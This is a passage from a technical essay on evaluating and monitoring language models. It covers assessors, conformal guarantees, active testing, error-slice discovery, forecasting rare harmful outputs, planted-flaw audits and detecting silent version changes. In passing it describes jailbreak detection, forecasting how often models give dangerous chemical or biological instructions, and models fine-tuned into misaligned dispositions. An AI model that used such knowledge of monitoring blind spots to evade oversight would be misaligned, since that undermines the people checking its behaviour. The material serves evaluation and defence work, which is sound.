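*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar curve to measure how predictable a language model's mistakes are. It pairs each model with an *assessor*, a second model that reads a question and estimates the chance that the language model will answer correctly. The pair rejects questions with low estimates, and an accuracy–rejection curve plots the language model's accuracy on the remaining questions against the share rejected. The main score is the largest share of questions the pair can accept while keeping errors below a set limit, such as 10%. Scoring the assessor alone would reward useless language models, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable.

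One study paired each of 41 models with 12 simple assessors and tested the 492 pairs on a set of exam questions. Most assessors were little better than chance at ranking successes above failures. The best model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, was right about 75% of the time, so the best pairs could accept many questions at a 20% error limit. The share of questions they could accept fell sharply at a 10% limit, and it was close to zero for every pair at limits stricter than 5%. The ranking of pairs also changed with the limit, so a single number can't replace the curve of share accepted against error limit. Results were worse on a different collection of questions. The assessors saw only the text of the question, so stronger ones might do better.

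*What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) defines an assessor as a predictor of another system's score. A refund assessor would predict whether the language model's decision will be right, while a surrogate predicts whether the model will escalate. Someone who knows that the model is 95% likely to be right still can't predict its decision without knowing the right one. The company shouldn't rely on the language model for a request that an assessor rejects, but it calls the language model when a surrogate abstains.

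Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, found that a model's answers can be predictable even when its mistakes are not. They trained *probes*, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal state, to predict what Llama 3.1 8B would answer after writing out its reasoning. The probes read the state at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and predicted its eventual answer better than chance on all eight sets of multiple-choice questions. But probes trained to predict whether the answer would be wrong gave results close to random. Ashok and May suggest that the model lacks the knowledge needed to recognise its own mistakes.

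The probes abstain when unsure. Ashok and May chose the lowest confidence threshold at which the probe matched the model on at least 90% of the validation questions it answered. On the multiple-choice sets, the probes answered 37% of test questions on average. Across 27 text classification data sets, using their answers to skip the model's reasoning reduced computing costs by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 points. The probes could also predict refusals, but how often they were confident enough to answer varied widely:

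| Prediction | Share of test inputs answered |
|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses a malicious request (WildJailbreak) | over 83% |
| Whether it declines an unanswerable question (SelfAware) | over 44% |
| Whether it declines an unanswerable question (KnownUnknown) | over 15% |
| Whether its answer will be low in confidence (three data sets) | typically about 4% |

On the three refusal data sets, the probes were right more than 90% of the time when they made a prediction. They require access to the model's internal state, so an outsider can't use them on a closed model.

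### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* turns a surrogate's probabilities into sets of decisions with a guaranteed error rate. The standard "split" version has four steps:

1. Fit a surrogate that gives a probability for each decision.
2. Take n new inputs and give each one a score: one minus the probability the surrogate gave to the target's actual decision.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable error rate.
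4. For a future input, predict the set of all decisions that would have a score of at most q.

The set then contains the target's decision with a probability of at least 1 − α:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

This works for any surrogate, however bad, as long as future inputs come from the same mix as the n calibration inputs, because a new input's score is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A bad surrogate produces larger sets. In the refund example, the set {escalate, don't escalate} always contains the correct answer but doesn't help predict which one it is.

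Ashok and May describe their probes as having a provable guarantee of this kind, but the theorem applies to all inputs together. It doesn't guarantee the 90% agreement they aim for on the inputs a probe answers. At their threshold, agreement on the validation data also only just reaches 90%, which leaves no margin for chance variation. When the probes predicted whether an answer would follow a required JSON format, agreement was as low as 84% on one data set. A safer rule would require a lower confidence bound on agreement, not just the observed share, to reach 90%. The conference abstract of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes cut successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by 91%.

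The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) calls *marginal* coverage. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the sets can contain the right answer too rarely in one subgroup and more often than necessary in another. In the refund example, legal threats make up 0.5% of requests. A 95% guarantee can therefore hold even if the sets never contain the model's decision on a legal threat, as long as they contain its decision on 95.5% of the other requests (0.995 × 95.5% ≈ 95%).

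One would like the guarantee to hold for every individual input, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. A guarantee for each of a list of groups is achievable, and *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats it as perhaps the simplest compromise:

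P(y ∈ C(x) | x in region r) ≥ 1 − α

The easiest method is to calibrate each region separately, which researchers call Mondrian conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) notes that this only works if the regions don't overlap, and develops a method for regions that do. Either way, the analyst must define the regions in advance.

Even with separate calibration, a region needs at least 19 calibration cases before the method can rule out any decision at 95%. With the five legal threats from a random sample of 1,000, step 3 would call for the sixth score when there are only five, so every set has to contain both decisions. With 385 threats, the refund tree's sets would still contain both, because the tree gives nearly all threats a low chance of escalation and the model escalates 60% of them. This is useful because it shows that the tree can't predict the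 model's decisions on threats.

### A reporting template

Yao and colleagues advise analysts to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, and to describe the data, the surrogate, the uncertainty and the known failures. For a surrogate of a language model's decisions, most of this fits in one table. The invented refund tree's might look like this, with the 615 other requests split by language:

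| Region | Share of requests | Test cases | Disagreements | Fidelity | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal threat | 0.5% | 385 | 231 | 40% | 36% |
| No legal threat, not in English | 2% | 12 | 0 | 100% | 78% |
| All other requests | 97.5% | 603 | 17 | 97.2% | 95.8% |
| Weighted average | 100% | 1,000 | – | 97.0% | – |

**Untested share:** 2% (requests not in English), with a minimum of 60 cases per region.

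The second row has perfect fidelity, but with only twelve cases, the true disagreement rate could still be 22%. If the tree were wrong on every request in that row, average fidelity would be 95.0% instead of 97.0%. The regions must not overlap, because the weights would then count some requests twice. A legal threat in Spanish, for example, belongs only in the first row.

If the surrogate can abstain, the table should also give the answer coverage in each region and the surrogate's fidelity on the requests it answers there. The report should give the model version, prompt and settings, the dates of the requests behind the weights, and the method for assigning requests to regions. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so a table with many regions needs stricter bounds. With 20 regions, an analyst who wants 95% confidence in all the bounds together can divide the 5% by 20, which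 raises the rule-of-three bound from 3/n to about 6/n.

The untested share includes only regions that someone has thought to list. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses a similar problem by developing an upper bound on the total probability of all kinds of failure that testing has not yet revealed. The bound stays valid however long testing continues. The paper checks it by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a known collection of 4,961, for which the true probability can be calculated.

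A simpler estimate, due to Good and Turing, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of random draws. If an analyst sorts 1,000 random refund requests into kinds and 12 kinds appear only once, about 1.2% of future requests will be of kinds not in the sample. The estimate depends on how finely the analyst divides the requests, and it doesn't measure how well the tree handles the missing kinds.

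## Searching for failures that random tests miss

An analyst can run a targeted test of legal threats only after thinking to look for them. In the invented refund example, the tree disagrees with the model on 3,000 of 100,000 requests a month, so 1,000 random test cases would contain about 30 disagreements. Only three of those would involve legal threats, and an analyst who read all 30 could easily miss the pattern.

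### Active testing

Active testing picks test cases that are likely to be informative, then corrects for the way it picked them. It needs a cheap model to guess where the errors are. For the refund tree, this could be a second surrogate, such as a small language model that reads the whole request. The procedure has four steps:

1. The small model reads every request in a large pool and estimates the chance that the tree and the target model disagree on it.
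2. The analyst draws requests at random, giving a higher probability to those where disagreement seems likely.
3. The target model decides the drawn requests, and the analyst records whether the tree matched it.
4. The analyst averages the results, giving less weight to requests that had a higher chance of selection.

If the procedure draws M requests without replacement from a pool of N, the weight of the m-th draw is

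vₘ = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ is the probability of drawing that request at that point. For a pool much larger than the test, this is close to 1 / (N × qₘ). If every request is equally likely, all the weights are 1.

Suppose the small model flags 5,000 of the month's requests as doubtful, and these include 2,000 of the tree's 3,000 errors. The analyst draws 500 test cases from the flagged requests and 500 from the rest, so each flagged case has a weight of about 0.1 and each of the others a weight of 1.9. On average, the test finds 200 errors among the flagged cases and 5.3 among the others. The disagreement rate would appear to be 20.5% without weights, but the weighted estimate is (200 × 0.1 + 5.3 × 1.9) / 1,000 = 3%, which is the true rate. Its standard error is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.54 for a random test of the same size.

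This gain in precision is modest, but the analyst now has 205 errors to study instead of 30. Hasan found no benefit from choosing prompts by disagreement when training a student, but finding errors is a different goal. The small model does have to flag the right requests. If it misses legal threats, as the tree does, they all fall in the unflagged group, and the test finds only 1.6 of the legal-threat errors on average, about half as many as a random test.

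Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, made the method practical for language models. They wanted to estimate how well a model performs, so the labels that took effort to collect were the correct answers, which the surrogate predicted. Earlier methods retrained the surrogate repeatedly as labels came in. Berrada and colleagues instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and left it unchanged. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model with 70 billion.

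In the median case, the squared error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. Reductions of 25% to 50% were typical, and the largest were about 80%. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 32% reduction is about what random sampling would achieve with 50% more labelled cases. The models were Llama 2 and Gemma 3, which are now old, and the tasks had short, fixed answers.

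The method did poorly in one case because of wrong labels. Of the 45 examples on which the tested model had the largest losses, 75% were mislabelled. A strong surrogate predicts that the tested model will be right on such examples, so the procedure rarely draws them. When it does draw one, the wrong label produces a large loss, which is magnified by the large weight given to rarely drawn examples. When the label is a language model's decision, an unusual answer on a single call could cause a similar error, so repeating the call for each drawn request is worthwhile.

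In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the weighted estimates were no better than random sampling when models wrote out their answers. If the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the tested model, that question is unlikely to be selected, but if it is, its very high weight can distort the whole estimate.

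Liu and colleagues therefore used the surrogate only to group the questions. It answered each question ten times, and they sorted the questions into five groups by how much its answers varied. They sampled at random within each group, taking relatively more from the groups with more variation. This reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28% across four benchmarks. With GPT-5.4 Nano as the surrogate, estimating GPT-5.4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions took 22 labels instead of 30.

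Nobody has to name these groups in advance, but the refund company can't tell what the tree gets wrong from a description like "requests on which the small model is uncertain." *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) similarly distinguishes active testing, which estimates average performance, from ranking prompts to find hidden failures.

### Fitting a second tree to the errors

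*Slice discovery* is the search for coherent groups of examples that a model tends to get wrong, as *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it. For a surrogate, the errors are its disagreements with the target, and a second decision tree can look for patterns in them:

1. Collect inputs with both the surrogate's and the target's decisions, and label each input "agree" or "disagree".
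2. Split the inputs at random into two halves.
3. Fit a small tree to the first half that predicts "disagree".
4. Write down the rule for each leaf with a high disagreement rate.
5. Apply those rules, unchanged, to the second half, and report only the ones that still have a high disagreement rate.

The second tree can use features that the first one lacked. It runs only occasionally, so a language model can label each request for dozens of concepts, even if that would cost too much in daily use.

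Suppose the refund company has 10,000 random requests with both decisions. The first half contains about 150 disagreements and 25 legal threats, and 15 of the disagreements are on legal threats. Splitting on legal threats reduces the impurity of the "disagree" labels by about 0.0033, almost the same as in the original fit, where splitting on the amount reduced impurity more. But the first tree already uses the amount, so the amount may explain few of the remaining errors, and the new tree may split on legal threats first. It can do so only if the minimum leaf size is 25 or less.

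If the second half also has 15 disagreements among 25 legal threats, the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement rate on legal threats is 39% to 79%, far above the rate of about 2.7% on other requests, which clearly confirms the pattern. With only 1,000 requests, each half would have two or three legal threats, and the analyst would probably miss the pattern. Active testing can help by supplying more errors, as long as the analyst uses the weights when estimating how common each pattern is.

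The second half is necessary because a search over many patterns will find some that look strong by chance. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured this effect. They compared Claude Haiku 4.5's error rates on questions with and without certain properties, which they listed in advance instead of fitting a tree. They then shuffled the properties among the questions to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

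On questions about long texts, one of 34 properties stood out from the shuffled ones. Questions with a high density of names had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest in the first half of the data, but the difference was only 5 points in the second half. Real patterns can shrink too. In a test that Repantis and colleagues built, questions that needed three table look-ups instead of one had an error rate 67 points higher in the first half and 48 points higher in the second.

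Repantis and colleagues also ran SliceLine, a program that searches for groups with high error rates. On the long texts, where the overall error rate was 51%, it found groups with error rates of 85% to 93%. Chance may explain much of this difference, since none of the properties they tested on those texts held up in both halves. An analyst can run a similar check on an error tree by repeatedly shuffling the "agree" and "disagree" labels, refitting the tree, and seeing how high the disagreement rate in its worst leaf gets by chance.

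However, a pattern may be real even if the procedure fails to confirm it. In simulations with about 150 cases, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 points for the procedure to confirm it 80% of the time. The simulated property applied to half of the cases, so a pattern that covers only a few cases would be even harder to confirm. No procedure of this kind can find a pattern that none of the available features expresses.

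### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

Some behaviour is so rare that it may not appear in a test. The refund tree can't reveal it either, because the tree imitates the model's most frequent decision on each request, and something the model does 1% of the time is never the most frequent.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to extract information from a test in which nothing goes wrong. They measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model shows the behaviour if it answers that query once. The forecast has four steps:

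1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test query, from the model's word probabilities or by repeating the call many times.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n would reach, where n is the number of queries expected in use.

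If the fitted line is log(share) = a × score + b, with a negative, the forecast is

score reached by one query in n = −(log n + b) / a

Suppose the refund model sometimes promises more money than the customer paid. In a test of 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest score is −2.0, a 0.06% probability of this mistake, and the highest is −1.5, or 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in requests therefore adds 0.5 to the highest score. Among 100,000 requests, the highest would be about −0.5, or 19%. If the same trend holds for the less risky requests, the company can expect about six such promises a month. A test that recorded one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would have a 94% chance of missing the mistake entirely.

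Measuring a small probability by calling the model repeatedly takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used 10 to 20 times fewer by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. Their method requires access to the model's internals.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. This is rough, since a predicted 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, but it can still show whether a problem is likely to appear at scale. The forecasts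 were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where the distributions differ, but they note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) add two requirements in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The line must stay straight beyond the test data, and the test must include the kinds of query with the highest scores. A shared distribution doesn't guarantee the second requirement. For example, a random test of 100 refund requests has a 61% chance of containing no legal threats. If legal threats provoke the bad promises, the line then describes only the safer requests, and the forecast is too low.

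This seems to be a problem in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low, possibly because they had generated all the queries about a given substance from the same instruction, which probably made the queries more alike. Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to fine-tune the model until its risks follow the line more closely, which a developer could do but an outside auditor could not.

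Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of misbehaviour at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the period when GPT-5.2 was in use, and counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. Changes in traffic alone accounted for errors of at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test environment and the real one mattered more, and one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common in use as forecast.

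These results apply only to behaviour common enough to count. Williams and colleagues write that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias this introduces, much as active testing does. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) warns that severe behaviour is concentrated where evaluation is weakest, so changing traffic may not have the same small effect on the worst cases as it has on common misbehaviour.

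### Planting flaws to test the search

A search for failures doesn't show how many it missed. One way to estimate the share it misses is to plant known flaws and see whether someone who doesn't know about them can find them. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using models that predict death or disability after a stroke. The audited models were logistic regressions, additive models, boosted trees and small neural networks, rather than language models, and were trained on 25 facts about each patient.

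Liu and Yang trained eight clean models and made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could send the model any patients but could see only the predictions. It had to write a surrogate and list the model's problems in a form that a program could check. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging before the audits began. They also wrote their own search script for comparison.

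| Planted flaw | Change to the predictions | Audits that found it | Models where the script found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | Log-odds lowered by 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversal | Effect of a known risk factor reversed | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Step | Log-odds raised or lowered by 1 above a cut-off, such as age 69 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

A drop of 1 in the log-odds would lower a 50% risk to 27%, so these flaws are large. The surrogates were long (a median of 128 terms) but faithful (a mean R² of 0.976). GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%). The three audits of each model always agreed, so this is equivalent to 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 99%.

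One of the flaws the auditor found affected only 1% of patients. In that model, being unconscious after the stroke lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. The flaw it missed affected 18% of patients but was the smallest of the reversals. The size of the error therefore seems to have mattered more for detection than the number of patients affected. This makes sense because the auditor can write queries about as many unconscious patients as it needs, while a random sample of 1,000 patients would include only about ten.

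But "unconscious" was one of the 25 inputs, so the auditor only had to vary it. Nobody has such a list for refund requests in free text, so an auditor would have to think of legal threats before testing them. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to look for. The script had the same advantage, plus a list of known risk factors, and it found all 24 flaws. So the study doesn't show how well a language model finds unknown kinds of flaws, where it would be most useful.

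GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. For steps and subgroups, the check required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Liu and Yang later sorted the failures:

| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Real, but smaller than the threshold (nearly all steps) | 412 | 38% |
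| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

In 68 of the 69 successful audits, the planted flaw was the first problem listed. This ranking helps only if the reader already knows that the model has a serious flaw, because 21 of the 24 audits of clean models also listed at least one problem. The first problem listed passed the check in only six of those audits.

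Liu and Yang recommend having a program check every report before a person reads it. This took little computation for their models, which could score a large batch of invented patients in a single call. A language model needs at least one call per request, and its answers vary. An audit of a flawed model listed ten problems on average. At 60 requests per problem, checking them all would take 600 calls, not counting repeats.

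The refund company could run a similar test without changing its language model. A colleague could put a program between the model and the analyst that reverses the decision whenever a request meets a secret condition, such as mentioning a wedding. Sovrano's experiments with rules planted in language models suggest that conditions combining several features would be harder to find. The colleague should include some of these, and some conditions as rare as legal threats, without telling the analyst what kinds to expect. Leaving some copies of the system unaltered would show how often the analyst reports a flaw that nobody planted.

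## Detecting that a new version behaves differently

A company that uses a language model through a provider's interface may not know when the model changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update a model's parameters, safety policies and serving software without changing the address that customers' programs call. Can the company use a surrogate of version 1 to detect that version 2 decides differently?

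Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the two versions' decisions on request x. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures drift as

drift = P(f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x))

Drift above zero isn't necessarily bad, since an update may improve the decisions. The measure doesn't detect changes in wording that leave the decision the same.

### Tracking disagreement with the old surrogate

The simplest monitor runs the frozen surrogate of version 1 alongside the live model and tracks how often the two disagree. It needs no extra calls to the model. Let D₁ be the surrogate's disagreement rate with version 1 and D₂ its disagreement rate with version 2. On the same mix of requests,

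|D₂ − D₁| ≤ drift ≤ D₁ + D₂

The first part holds because each changed decision moves the number of disagreements by at most one. The second holds because two versions that both match the surrogate on a request also match each other. A change in the disagreement rate is therefore evidence of drift, but a steady rate does not rule out drift. If each version disagrees with the surrogate on 3% of requests, the drift could be anything from 0% to 6%.

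The disagreement rate can also change because the inputs change. In the invented refund example, the tree does badly on requests that contain legal threats. If these doubled from 0.5% to 1% of requests, average fidelity would fall from 97.0% to 96.7% even if the model stayed the same.

One way to separate the two causes is to measure fidelity in each region and weight the results by the old shares. Another is to track how often the frozen tree predicts an escalation, because that rate can change only if the inputs do. But this second check wouldn't reveal the extra legal threats if they were spread evenly over the tree's leaves, since the tree doesn't use legal threats as a feature.

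### Why fidelity can rise when the model gets worse

Suppose version 2 stops escalating legal threats and otherwise decides exactly as version 1 did. Each month, 300 customers who would have reached a human no longer do. The tree never predicted those escalations, so it now matches the model's decisions on all 500 legal threats instead of 200, and its average fidelity rises from 97.0% to 97.3%. An alarm triggered only by a fall in fidelity would not go off, and a manager might take the rise as good news.

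An alarm for changes in either direction would need a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from D₁ to D₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an analyst needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [D₁(1 − D₁) + D₂(1 − D₂)] / (D₁ − D₂)²

requests from each version. With rates of 3.0% and 2.7%, n is about 48,000, or two weeks of traffic under each version. If a long log has already established version 1's rate precisely, about 25,000 requests from version 2 are enough. Tracking the escalation rate without any surrogate is slightly worse: it falls from 4.0% to 3.7%, and detecting that takes about 65,000 requests per version.

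Some changes cannot be detected from fidelity and the escalation rate, however much data is collected. If version 2 also starts escalating 300 complaints about late delivery that neither version 1 nor the tree would escalate, fidelity stays at 97.0% and the escalation rate at 4.0%, although 600 decisions a month have changed.

An average score can hide a real change in behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical advice and tested them for several kinds of misaligned behaviour. In a preliminary run with seven kinds, the average score did not change, although the models had clearly shifted on two of them.

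For the refund tree, the analyst can solve this problem by monitoring each region separately. In the earlier test on 385 legal threats, the tree's fidelity was 40%. If the tree matches version 2 on four legal threats in a row, the probability of that result under version 1 would have been 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The analyst can detect the change this way only if they have already listed legal threats as a region and recorded the tree's low fidelity there.

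### Paired replay

*Paired replay* means sending the same stored inputs to both versions and comparing the decisions one by one. The mix of inputs can't affect the result, and changes in opposite directions can't cancel out. If both versions always give the same answer to the same request, a single difference proves that the model has changed. The chance of finding at least one in n random requests is

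1 − (1 − drift)ⁿ

Version 2 decides 0.3% of requests differently, so an analyst who replays about 1,000 random requests has a 95% chance of finding a change. Among legal threats, 60% of the decisions change, so replaying four of those requests is enough.

If 1,000 random requests show no difference, the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the drift, which is the size of the change that removed every escalation of a legal threat. When a test finds no change, Kaplan recommends always reporting how large a change it could have missed.

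*Test Before You Deploy* proposes that companies run such checks automatically and block an update that fails. This works if the provider offers both versions for a while. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the company can only find out afterwards.

### When the same version gives different answers

If the model varies between identical calls, some differences in a replay are noise. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from 2023 in which the same version disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. The analyst should therefore also replay each version against itself. Let d₁₂ be the share of requests on which one call to each version gives different decisions, and let d₁₁ and d₂₂ be the shares on which two calls to the same version do. With two possible decisions,

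d₁₂ − (d₁₁ + d₂₂) / 2 = average of (p₁(x) − p₂(x))²

where p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities that each version escalates request x. The left side is zero only if the probabilities are the same on every request. Subtracting the noise in this way corrects the estimate but doesn't make it precise. Suppose each version disagrees with itself on 2.8% of requests, and the 0.3% that changed are stable in both versions. Then d₁₂ is 3.1%, and telling 3.1% from 2.8% takes about 50,000 requests if the analyst measures the two rates on separate samples. Random replay with single calls would be no better than the disagreement monitor.

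It is much cheaper to repeat only the calls that matter:

1. Send 1,000 stored requests to both versions once. On average, about 31 decisions differ, 28 of them because of noise.
2. Call each version ten more times on those 31 requests, which takes 620 calls.
3. Ignore the first answers and compare the new ones. A request that version 1 escalates ten times out of ten and version 2 never escalates has really changed.

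The analyst picked these requests because their first answers differed, so it is important to ignore those answers. The same precaution applies to targeted replay, because with 2.8% noise, replaying four legal threats has an 11% chance of showing at least one difference even when nothing has changed.

Kaplan checked the whole procedure with a *null test*, which compares each model with itself. On one set of questions, two samples from the same configuration differed significantly in 2 of 40 model configurations, as expected by chance at the 5% level. The smallest drift that a test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors, so detecting a drift half that size takes four times as many questions. With only 35 harmful requests, the smallest change in the refusal rate that Kaplan could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 percentage points.

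Kaplan also treats six paraphrases of a question as one piece of evidence, because a model tends to answer them alike. For the same reason, 50 refund requests copied from one template provide much less evidence than 50 that different customers wrote.

Some settings can also hide a change. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that was 75% harmful and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, they behaved almost identically on questions about self-interest. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on the mostly harmful advice gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. If the refund company might switch reasoning off to save money, it should replay its requests with reasoning on and off.

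### When the old version is gone

Once a provider has withdrawn version 1, the company can replay stored requests only to version 2 and compare its decisions with version 1's recorded ones. This works as well as a full replay if the company prepared for it. Each record needs the complete request, the instructions and the settings. It also needs several answers from version 1, because nobody can measure that version's noise later. The store should also contain enough cases from every listed region. A month's log already contains about 500 legal threats, but it may record only one answer to each.

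If the company kept the requests but not the decisions, or if it wants to know how version 1 would have handled a new kind of request, the surrogate has to stand in for version 1. Its errors then look like drift. For requests that are in English and contain no legal threat, which make up 97.5% of the total, the tree matched version 1 on 97.2% of test cases, so a disagreement rate of about 3% with version 2 is no evidence of drift. For a new product that version 1 never handled, there is no fidelity figure to compare with, so disagreement could mean either that the model changed or that the tree predicts version 1's decisions poorly for that product.

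### Detecting any change without a surrogate

Some methods ignore the refund decisions altogether and test whether anything about the model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Because these fluctuate between identical calls, the method averages them over several calls before and after a possible change:

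S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

It then shuffles the calls between "before" and "after" many times. If few shuffles give an S as large as the real one, the model has probably changed.

They tested this on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one. Log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly running a set of algebra questions. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year for the first method and $332 for the second, at the prices they assumed for GPT-4.1. The method could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, reveal these probabilities. (An endpoint is one model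 as served by one provider.)

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced B3IT, a method that needs only the model's output. It relies on *border inputs*, short prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. A model gives each token a score, and the odds between two tokens whose scores differ by δ are e^(δ/T), where T is the temperature. If two tokens are tied, each appears half the time. A change to the model that moves their scores apart by 0.05 raises one token's share to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at a temperature of 0.01. If one token was already well ahead, the same change would have no visible effect at low temperature.

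B3IT uses border inputs, which are prompts that get more than one answer at the lowest temperature. It finds them by sending many random prompts three times each. It records 50 answers to each of five border inputs, then compares them with three new answers per prompt at each check. With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, its AUC was 0.9, compared with 0.61 for the next-best method that used only outputs at the same cost. The researchers found border inputs for about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had redirected one of the eight to a different model.

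After the model changes, the old border inputs may no longer be close to a tie, so the analyst may have to find new ones. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using one fixed set of prompts for every model.

Neither log-probability tracking nor B3IT shows whether a change matters. Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes across 189 endpoints. In one of them, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converted text to tokens. But the alarms are rare enough to investigate, at about 0.9 per endpoint per year for log-probability tracking and about 2.4 for B3IT, which found eight changes. The refund company could replay its stored requests after every alarm at little cost.

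The identifiers that providers supply are not enough to detect that a new version behaves differently. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, studied "system_fingerprint", a field that OpenAI attaches to some responses to identify the configuration that produced them. They sent one fixed prompt to six model names for two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints, even the names that are supposed to refer to a fixed, dated version. No fingerprint made up more than 19% of a name's responses.

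These fingerprints don't show that the models' behaviour changed. The dated GPT-4o version from August 2024 had 129 of them in the spring of 2026, but log-probability tracking found no change in the same version between June and December 2025. The periods differ, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that most new fingerprints reflect hardware or software changes that barely affect the output. OpenAI's newer interface also lacks the fingerprint field.

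### Testing text and chosen behaviours

A third approach compares large collections of text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as length and sentiment. They compared the distributions of these features with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method needs only the models' output and can detect subtle shifts in tone. For example, it detected the effect of adding "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever" to a model's instructions, even though the model was also told to ignore that sentence.

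The method is much less sensitive to changes that affect few texts. Dima and colleagues mixed the output of two OpenAI models in different proportions and tested whether they could tell the mixtures apart. With 22,000 texts, they detected every difference of three percentage points from word count, 84% of differences of two points, and none of one point. Legal threats make up 0.5% of refund requests, so a change in how the model answers them would probably go unnoticed. Each test also takes millions of tokens.

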